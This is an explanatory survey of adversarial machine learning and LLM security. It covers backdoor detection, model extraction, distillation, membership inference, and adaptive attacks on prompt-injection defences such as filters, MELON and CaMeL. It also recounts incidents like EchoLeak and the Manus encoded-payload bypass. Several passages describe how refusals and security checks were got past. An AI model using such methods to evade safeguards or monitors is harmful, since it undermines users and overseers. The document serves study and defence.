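Some detectors can find backdoors without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used only the parameters to identify a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. An attacker who trained against the method could keep the trigger from ranking first. A trigger can also be a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, rather than a particular string. Qin, Hua and colleagues could recover triggers of this kind from toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

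These detectors are useful against careless attackers. A positive result is good evidence because someone can test the suspected trigger, but a negative result is much weaker, especially if the model came from someone the user has reason to distrust.

### What a signature proves

Publishers can also digitally sign a hash of the model file, which lets users check that their copy is exactly the one the publisher signed. This protects against tampering between the publisher and the user, but not against a dishonest publisher or changes made after the check.

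| What happened | Does the signature check pass? |
|---|---|
| An intruder altered the file on a download site | No |
| A stranger published a lookalike model and signed it with their own key | Yes, unless the user checks whose key it is |
| The publisher trained a backdoor into the model and then signed it | Yes |
| The publisher signed a model that turns harmful when compressed | Yes |
| The user compressed the model | No, even if the compressed model is harmless |
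| Rowhammer flipped a bit after the software loaded the model | Yes, because the file hasn't changed |

A model's provenance record can also cover its code and the earlier models it was built from, but even an accurate record can fail to reveal a backdoor. In the version of the loan classifier that deceives the stronger tester, the data and algorithm are what the bank ordered, so the record would also have to show where the random numbers came from.

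### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction can be very easy if the model is simple and reports exact probabilities. An attacker can submit the single word "prize" to the toy spam filter, get 95.26%, and reverse the logistic formula:

ln(0.9526 / 0.0474) ≈ 3

This is the weight of "prize", so one query per word recovers the whole filter. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) introduced this equation-solving attack and another for decision trees, and demonstrated extraction on Amazon and BigML services. The BigML credit model that researchers copied with 1,150 queries was a decision tree, which checks a series of conditions, such as whether an applicant's income is above a cut-off, and then outputs a score. An attacker can vary one detail at a time and see when the score changes. Finding a cut-off between 0 and 1,000,000 to the nearest unit takes about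 20 queries, because each query halves the range.

If the service returns only "approve" or "reject", copying becomes harder, but an attacker can still train a substitute model on the answers.

A large language model has too many parameters to recover one at a time, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of *d* numbers, *v*, into a score for each possible next token:

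*z* = *Wv*

If *d* is 1,024 and there are 50,000 tokens, each output is a list of 50,000 scores, but every such list is a combination of the same 1,024 basic lists. Once an attacker has collected 1,024 sufficiently different outputs, each new one is a combination of those, which reveals *d*. The same outputs determine *W*, except that the attacker can't distinguish *W* and *v* from *WA* and *A*⁻¹*v*, which give the same scores for any invertible matrix *A*.

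This showed that *d* was 1,024 for the ada model and 2,048 for babbage, values OpenAI had not published. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that recovering the layer from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attacker still doesn't have the other layers, so the recovered layer is far from a working copy of the model.

### Whether distillation is an attack

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, copying its behaviour without recovering its parameters. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many accounts may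 have looked like ordinary customers. Patterns across accounts, including shared payment methods and tens of thousands of variations on similar prompts, were more revealing. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which gave the developers examples of reasoning to train on.

These are one company's allegations against its competitors, but the House Homeland Security Committee report says federal investigations also found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. It also raises the argument that American developers trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles.

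In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard practice. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that copying a leading model without authorisation breaks developers' terms of use, but that a House committee wanted the government to treat it as industrial espionage. A bill introduced in spring 2026 would make offenders eligible for sanctions. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

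Distillation is not an attack merely because it breaks the terms of use. A ban on training a competing model on a system's outputs is a rule for users, like a ban on using a chatbot for fraud. A customer who breaks it from a single genuine account receives only answers that the system was meant to give. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of other people's conversations, which involves no contact with the system.

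An honest customer who distils a model is breaking a contract, but the campaigns that Anthropic describes went further. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it bans fraudulent accounts. Its system enforces these restrictions, so anyone who uses thousands of fake accounts to get round them is attacking the system, whatever they do with the outputs.

The customer in the BigML case also sent only permitted queries, but was supposed to get predictions and came away with the model itself. Distillation produces an imitation, and the original parameters stay secret. This difference is partly a matter of degree, since a good enough imitation may be worth as much to a competitor as the original. A developer could reasonably have a policy that its answers, taken together, must not be enough to copy the model. Distillation would then violate confidentiality even from an account opened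 honestly, though the case for calling it a violation would be stronger if the developer had built something to enforce the policy.

### Membership inference and extracted text

Queries can also reveal information about a model's training data. Membership inference only confirms that a record was in that data, but this can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

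The attack works because models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on. Some records are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them, so a low loss doesn't prove that a record was in the training data. To allow for this, the attacker can train several substitute models with the record and several without it, then check which group's losses on the record are closer to the real model's.

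Training-data extraction recovers the data a model was trained on. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked them to continue it word for word, and kept asking for more. If a model refused, they tried random variations in the request's spelling and formatting until it complied. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, which a model could hardly produce by chance. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

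| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Most of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. The researchers ran the tests in August and September 2025, and developers have since released much newer models. When the researchers checked again in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

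Getting past the refusals of Claude and GPT-4.1 was clearly an attack. A plain request was enough with Gemini and Grok, so the researchers had no refusal to defeat, though those models' developers may have had an implicit policy against reproducing whole books. Whether the output infringes copyright is a separate question. A German court has ruled that both the text a model produces and the copy memorised in its parameters can infringe, but that ruling is under appeal.

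### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single training record, however clever the attack. Let *M* be a training procedure that uses some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in that *D* contains one extra record. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set *S* of possible results,

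P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

A small *ε* means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. *δ* allows for a small chance that this fails.

The formula directly limits membership inference. Let *S* be all the trained models that would lead the attacker to say "this record was in the data". If the record wasn't in the data, the probability of landing in *S* is the false alarm rate. If it was, the probability is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies. With *ε* = 1, *δ* = 0 and a false alarm rate of 1%,

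share of members identified ≤ *e*¹ × 0.01 + 0 ≈ 2.7%

If half the people the attacker checks are members, up to 73% of the attacker's claims of membership could still be right, but if only one in 100 is a member, at most about 2.7% could be.

This protection depends heavily on *ε*. With *ε* = 8, *e*^*ε* is about 2,981, and the same calculation gives a meaningless limit far above 100%.

The protection comes from adding noise, which reduces accuracy. Suppose a bank publishes how many borrowers in a group defaulted. With *ε* = 1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 borrowers. This changes the default rate by about 0.014 percentage points for a group of 10,000 but about 14 points for a group of ten, so small groups lose the most accuracy.

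To train a neural network privately, developers usually limit how much each example can affect an update and then add noise to the total. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with *ε* = 8 and about 57% with *ε* = 1, both without extra data. Ordinary training of similar networks gives about 95%.

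Differential privacy also gives a record much weaker protection if the training data contains many copies of it. Ten copies turn *ε* = 1 into *ε* = 10, and *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000. A patient's record may appear only once, but a popular novel probably appears in many places on the web, so developers who want to stop a model from reproducing it would have to remove the duplicates first.

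## Defences against an attacker who adapts

Differential privacy and randomised smoothing come with proofs. The evidence for most other defences comes from tests, and the results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it.

Suppose the owner of the toy spam filter notices spammers adding "meeting" and "agenda" to their messages, and makes the filter ignore both words in any message containing "prize". The filter now catches all of last year's spam. But a spammer who knows the rule can write "award" instead of "prize". The message then contains "free", "meeting" and "agenda", so its weights total −4 and the filter gives it a 2% chance of being spam.

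Let *s*(*a*, *D*) be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*. A test with last year's spam measures *s*(*a*₀, *D*) for an attack *a*₀ that existed before the defence did. The owner needs to know

max over *a* in *K* of *s*(*a*, *D*)

where *K* is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Since *a*₀ is in *K*, the test gives a lower bound on this maximum. A result of 0% is compatible with a true figure of 100%.

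An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound, but usually a much better one. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. They note that this is slow and difficult, so many new defences look powerful at first but quickly fail.

### Obfuscated gradients

The best-known example involves image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers just accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of each defence had argued that it would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprived the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

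The linear cat-and-dog classifier has 10,000 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01, so moving every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction lowers the score by 1. Suppose the developer rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

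But the classifier is no safer. If the brightness values are evenly spread, a change of 0.01 pushes about 10% of the pixels across a rounding boundary. Each of those 1,000 pixels jumps by 0.1 and lowers the score by 0.001, so the total drop is still 1. To find the right direction, the attacker can run the classifier with the rounding and compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. Athalye and colleagues used this method, with suitable approximations, against defences that left gradients missing or wrong.

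Other defences changed each image at random, so a gradient computed once was misleading. The researchers instead averaged the gradient over many random changes, as an attacker does when designing a printed sign. A few defences ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous, so the researchers rewrote the problem in different variables.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) describes attacks on seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set. The six had accuracies of 9% or less under attack. Adversarial training, which did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy in the version tested, and its designers' claims held up.

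Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that attackers without access to the parameters do better than attackers with it, which happened in the 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues. Later researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of them and still get its apparent strength from obfuscated gradients.

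### Twelve defences for language models

Seven years after that study, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that developers of language-model defences were repeating the error. Most tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The designers of most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

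"The Attacker Moves Second" describes automated attacks that all repeat the same loop. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to produce new candidates. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores the results. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model's parameters also change as it learns which texts work. A gradient attack was less reliable, because text consists of separate tokens and can't change by tiny amounts as a pixel can. The study also included a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

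The table shows their results for eight versions of an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work, travel bookings and similar jobs while some of the material it reads contains injections. The search attack was limited to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
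|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
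| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Of the remaining five defences, three train the model to resist attacks. The search attack raised the attack success rate against one of these, MetaSecAlign, from a reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt. Data Sentinel checks whether a second model can repeat a secret word after reading the suspect text. The attack got past this check and made the main model do the attacker's task about as well as an undefended model would.

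Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker considerably, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with a request only to summarise the same material, and raises an alarm if both runs lead to the same actions. Against a Llama model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON. With a full description, it succeeded 95% of the time by adding a condition that the agent should behave innocently if its task was to summarise.

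Testing with the fixed attack also understated how vulnerable the models were without defences. The fixed attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

These tests are severe because when the search program attacked filters, it received their confidence scores, which an outsider would seldom see. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker learns only whether each attempt worked and doesn't know which defence is running. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini, but this more realistic attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time.

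### The limits of filters

An injection filter is a classifier that estimates the chance that incoming text contains an attack and blocks the text if that chance exceeds a threshold. Many of the texts that got past the filters presented the attacker's action as a routine step needed to finish the user's task. Real office documents are full of such steps, so a filter strict enough to catch these texts would also block a lot of legitimate text. This tradeoff appears in the table, where agents with the Protect AI or PIGuard filter completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent.

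Even a very accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year, of which 100 contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest applications will catch 99 attacks and flag 999 honest applications. The one attacker who gets through can tell others which wording worked. For this reason, Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

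Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. But the attacks got past combinations of filters too.

### What theory rules out

Vassilev and colleagues cite several proofs that certain kinds of defence can't be complete. What the proofs mean in practice depends on their assumptions.

For any behaviour a language model might show, however rarely, some prompt will trigger it. This result proves only that such a prompt exists, and the prompt might not fit into a loan application. The result also covers only the model's output, not what the surrounding software does in response. If the bank's assistant has no tool for making payments, no prompt can make it pay anyone.

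*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that filtering outputs by their meaning can be an undecidable problem, which means no procedure gives the right answer in every case. The argument relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, since a user can ask for an answer in a form the filter can't interpret. A user can also assemble a forbidden answer from permitted parts. The bank could largely avoid these problems by restricting the assistant's output to "approve", "reject" or "refer to an officer", but it would lose the written explanation.

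For images, detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. Suppose a detector never flags a genuine photograph, and flags every misclassified image within a distance *ε* of one. Anyone could use it to build a robust classifier. Given a suspect image *x′*, the new classifier would search all the images within *ε*/2 of *x′* for one that the detector accepts, and return the ordinary classifier's answer for that image. If *x′* is within *ε*/2 of a genuine photograph *x*, the search will succeed, because *x* qualifies. Any image it finds is within *ε* of *x* and was not flagged, so the ordinary classifier must be right about it. Anyone who claims to have such a detector is therefore also claiming to have solved robust classification. The proof ignores computing time, though, and this search would take far too long to run.

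Detectors that look for unusual inputs can't be reliable if normal and abnormal inputs overlap. For example, an honest applicant and a dishonest one could submit identical payslips, and the bank couldn't tell from the files who was honest.

Even a defence that someone can beat may make attacks too expensive for most attackers, which is why Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a success is worth *G* to the attacker, attacking is profitable only when *pG* > *c*. Suppose a forged application costs $100 to prepare and a fraudulent loan is worth $5,000. The fraud is profitable if more than 2% of attempts succeed, so a defence that reduces the success rate from 10% to 1% makes it unprofitable. Such a defence helps less if the attacker can practise cheaply on a copy of the system, or if one success would be catastrophic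 for the bank.

### Assuming the model will be fooled

Because current defences are incomplete, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injections will sometimes work and limit the consequences. The oldest way to do this is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The bank could let its assistant open the current applicant's file and nothing else. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

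The bank can limit the damage further by starting a fresh copy of the assistant for each application, so that hidden text in one PDF can't affect the next applicant. It can also require a person to approve consequential actions, such as marking an income as verified.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) combines these ideas in a rule of thumb. Until someone can reliably detect injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

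- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The bank's assistant has all three properties, since it reads applicants' PDFs, opens customer files and updates records. The bank could make it read-only, limit it to documents from trusted sources, or block its access to customer files and the real loan system. If the assistant needs all three properties, Meta says it shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. An agent's properties can also change during a session. It might research employers on the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any customer files.

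Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It covers only the worst outcomes, so it does not cover a read-only assistant that gives a misleading recommendation.

### CaMeL

The Rule of Two treats everything an agent reads in a session alike. A more precise approach is to track where each piece of information came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this by building on a proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). In that proposal, one language model plans and has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

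Suppose a loan officer asks the assistant to read an applicant's payslip and email the employer to confirm the salary. With CaMeL, this would go as follows:

1. The planner receives the officer's request and a description of the tools, but not the payslip. It writes a short program that opens the payslip, has the reader extract the salary and the employer's email address, and sends a request for confirmation to that address.
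2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the PDF and labels the contents as coming from the applicant.
3. The reader returns a number and an email address. Hidden text in the PDF may fool it, but the program contains no step for marking the income as verified, and the reader can't add one. The planner never sees the reader's answer.
4. The interpreter stores the number and the address with the label attached. Anything computed from them later inherits it.
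5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the bank's policy, which allows such requests only to addresses in the bank's own register of employers. This address came from the applicant, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the officer.

CaMeL adds the last two steps. If the system had only a planner and a reader, the applicant could have hidden an instruction to return a friend's address, and the friend would have confirmed any salary. The plan would have been what the officer wanted, but the applicant would have chosen the data in it. Willison acknowledges that his original design had this flaw.

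CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, also record who may read a piece of information, so the same check could stop the assistant from emailing one customer's salary to another customer.

### How CaMeL performs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results for CaMeL. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection within its threat model succeeded.

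Later tests by other researchers have mostly confirmed CaMeL's security but not its usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on the same model. But agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents.

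A likely reason is that the planner has to write a working program without access to any of the data. With one model, 68% of runs failed to produce a program the interpreter could run. The original test used o3, a much stronger model, so CaMeL may reduce usefulness less as models get better at programming.

A weak model does more damage if it also writes the security rules. In Progent, for instance, the agent's model drafts a list of permitted actions and ordinary software enforces it. Xu and colleagues found that these lists let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. An error in the list can let an attacker in, while CaMeL usually just fails at the task when the model writes a faulty program.

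CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, takes these decisions away from the model. Before reading any outside data, it fixes every action that could change something, and it allows emails and payments only to recipients the user named or confirmed. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against it, and it used less than a fifth as many tokens as CaMeL, but it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks.

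Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops agent security tools, object that researchers have tested designs like CaMeL almost entirely with fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their study because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked, since the agent makes its plan before reading the injected text. Planning first is a good reason to expect the designs to hold up better than filters, but they still need an adaptive test.

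The adaptive tests so far are small and mostly encouraging. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent with text that presented the malicious action as already authorised. On average, this succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary attack and 25.8% with no defence. However, the disguise may have made the agent less inclined to obey, so the attack may have been weak. Xu and colleagues planted a false record that matched the user's description of the real one, which succeeded against CaMeL in 2 of 104 attempts.

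### Gaps between agents, sessions and policies

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator got data about job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. A malicious instruction in the database passed through the first two agents harmlessly, labelled as untrusted. But the orchestrator then included it in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats every request as trusted. The notification agent emailed the data to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

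Their solution is to send instructions and data between agents separately, which preserves the labels. In their tests, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, compared with 0.2% for agents protected individually and 12.9% for unprotected ones. It also made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

*SPA* (2026) extends this kind of design to agents that keep information between requests. If the bank's assistant stores an applicant's claim about an employer, it also has to store the label that shows who made the claim.

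Policies can leak information too. Suppose the bank's assistant sends an email only if a customer's salary is above some amount. An outsider who can tell whether the email went out learns whether the salary is above that amount, without being sent the figure. An attacker who could vary the amount could soon work out the salary, as with the cut-offs in a decision tree. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that whether a policy blocked an action can also depend on a secret. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system.

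CaMeL also checks each action only when it is about to happen. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. The bank could require every plan to get confirmation from the employer before marking an income as verified. The checker would examine every path through the plan and send a faulty plan back to the planner for repair. This catches missing steps, but a false confirmation would still pass.

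### False content, approval fatigue and lost usefulness

None of these designs can detect false information in a document. If the payslip is forged, the reader will extract the wrong salary, and the assistant may recommend approval without breaking any rule. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly did not aim to defend against misleading text. The bank still needs to check the salary against another source, as it did before it had an assistant.

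False content can also change which permitted action an agent takes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical interface. Their planner writes a program with many branches in advance, such as one for closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent then follows its approved plan, clicks the notice and lands on the attacker's website. The researchers also tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model for confirmation, but they designed attacks that exploit the weaknesses of each.

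Human approval helps only if the person is paying attention. If an officer approves 50 actions a day and one in 5,000 is malicious, the officer will see a malicious one about every 100 working days, and by then may be clicking "yes" out of habit. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The bank can send fewer requests by asking only about consequential actions, but someone then has to decide which actions those are and keep the policy up to date.

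Better engineering can recover some of the lost usefulness. Foerster and colleagues' agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the protection, and did better with stronger planners. But some tasks don't fit these designs because the steps to follow are in the untrusted text. For example, if a customer writes in to change an address and close an account, an officer might tell the assistant to do whatever the letter asks, but the planner can't write the program because it can't read the letter.

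Ma and colleagues found that requests like this are also the easiest to attack. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the agent to find out from the text what to do than when the user specified the action. An injected instruction is hard to tell from a legitimate one if the user has asked the agent to follow whatever instructions it finds. The bank could have the assistant list the requests in the letter and let the officer choose which to carry out, which is safer but leaves the officer with more of the work.

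## Attacks on deployed systems outside the laboratory

Most published success rates for attacks on AI systems come from benchmarks and competitions, which don't measure how often criminals attack systems in ordinary use or how much damage they do. Evidence about deployed systems is weakest when researchers have only demonstrated an attack on a commercial product, stronger when someone has found the attack in the wild, and strongest when the attack has caused a documented loss. A demonstration doesn't establish that any criminal has tried the attack, and an attack found in the wild may never have worked.

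Lists of "real-world" attacks often mix these kinds of evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Some of the attacks wouldn't have achieved anything a realistic attacker wanted. In other cases, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who would want to do the same maliciously.

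### Demonstrations against commercial products

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers printed altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions, and they did not need the system's parameters.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2024) tested published attacks on several commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they didn't generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

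One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the system throughout the car's approach. Suppose the attack hides the sign in 95% of video frames, and the system examines 60 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of the system never recognising the sign would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Keeping signs in memory also makes it easier for an attacker to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, since a brief mistake may be enough.

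*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined Gmail, which uses a small model to identify each attachment's file type and route it to a suitable malware scanner. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, the researchers could make the model misidentify it 90% of the time, which sent it to the wrong scanner. Google has since deployed a defence that the researchers helped develop. An attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time against the defended model.

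Attacks on products built on language models mostly use prompt injection. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. (Its number in the public register of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.) The attack went roughly as follows:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions addressed to the assistant.
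2. The employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, and its search component retrieved the email along with confidential material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put some of the confidential material into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the secret in it, to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. The attack also got past Microsoft's injection filter and its restrictions on outside links. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

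Manus, an agent that can read its user's Gmail, had a flaw that let the sender of an email run code in the agent's environment. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security company Salt Labs found it in 2026. The researchers first emailed a plain hidden instruction. Manus started to follow it, but a security check stopped the action and warned the user. They then sent a short program in an unusual encoding that the check didn't recognise. Manus ran the program while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards. The program was harmless. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and it has since been fixed.

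Some attacks on agents don't involve fooling the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant runs any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Training Claude to resist prompt injections wouldn't have helped, because the request looked exactly like one from the user.

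### Injections found on web pages

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint reported ten prompt injections found on public web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several as fairly innocuous, such as a claim that the copyright owner had forbidden AI to answer questions about the page and an instruction to credit a named consultant and recommend hiring him. Others were designed to make a coding agent delete files, obtain a secret access key, or send $5,000 through a PayPal link.

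Forcepoint's researcher thought the payment instructions were too specific to be a probe and were meant for immediate use. That seems plausible, but it isn't evidence that any agent paid. The intent behind the request for the key is less clear. It also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking contests, so it may have been part of an exercise.

Google's much larger search of the web archive Common Crawl found few malicious injections. But like Forcepoint's, the search looked for planted text and could not measure how many agents followed it. A web archive also leaves out email and private documents, where an attacker can target a particular victim.

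Planting such text could be worthwhile even at a very low success rate. If one in 5,000 agents that read the PayPal instructions made the payment, each agent's visit would be worth a dollar to the attacker on average, and adding a hidden line to a page costs almost nothing. The agent would also need a way to pay. In a consumer survey that TechRadar cites, 20% of respondents had given agents access to financial accounts and 36% to email. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack.

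### Documented losses

One loss is fairly clearly due to prompt injection. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records that an attacker posted a message in Morse code on the social network X and got two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a cryptocurrency wallet.

In larger thefts, the thieves often use AI as a tool. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) puts the year's cryptocurrency thefts at over $600 million by late April, and reports that groups linked to North Korea used AI to make deepfakes, deceive staff and find vulnerabilities. This was misuse rather than an attack on an AI system.

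The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is harder to classify. The FBI attributed it to a North Korean state-sponsored group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published an initial account on 3 November:

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got an engineer to download a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software | The engineer wanted Homebrew to install an AI coding tool |
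| September | Posed as recruiters and got another engineer to download a malicious "assignment" | None reported |
| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers | Binance's own tool was compromised |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a malicious script that launched the theft | None reported |

Binance had noticed the June intrusion and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that in October the attackers found permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs, on one of the computers they had taken over. Nine days later, they used a container to launch the theft.

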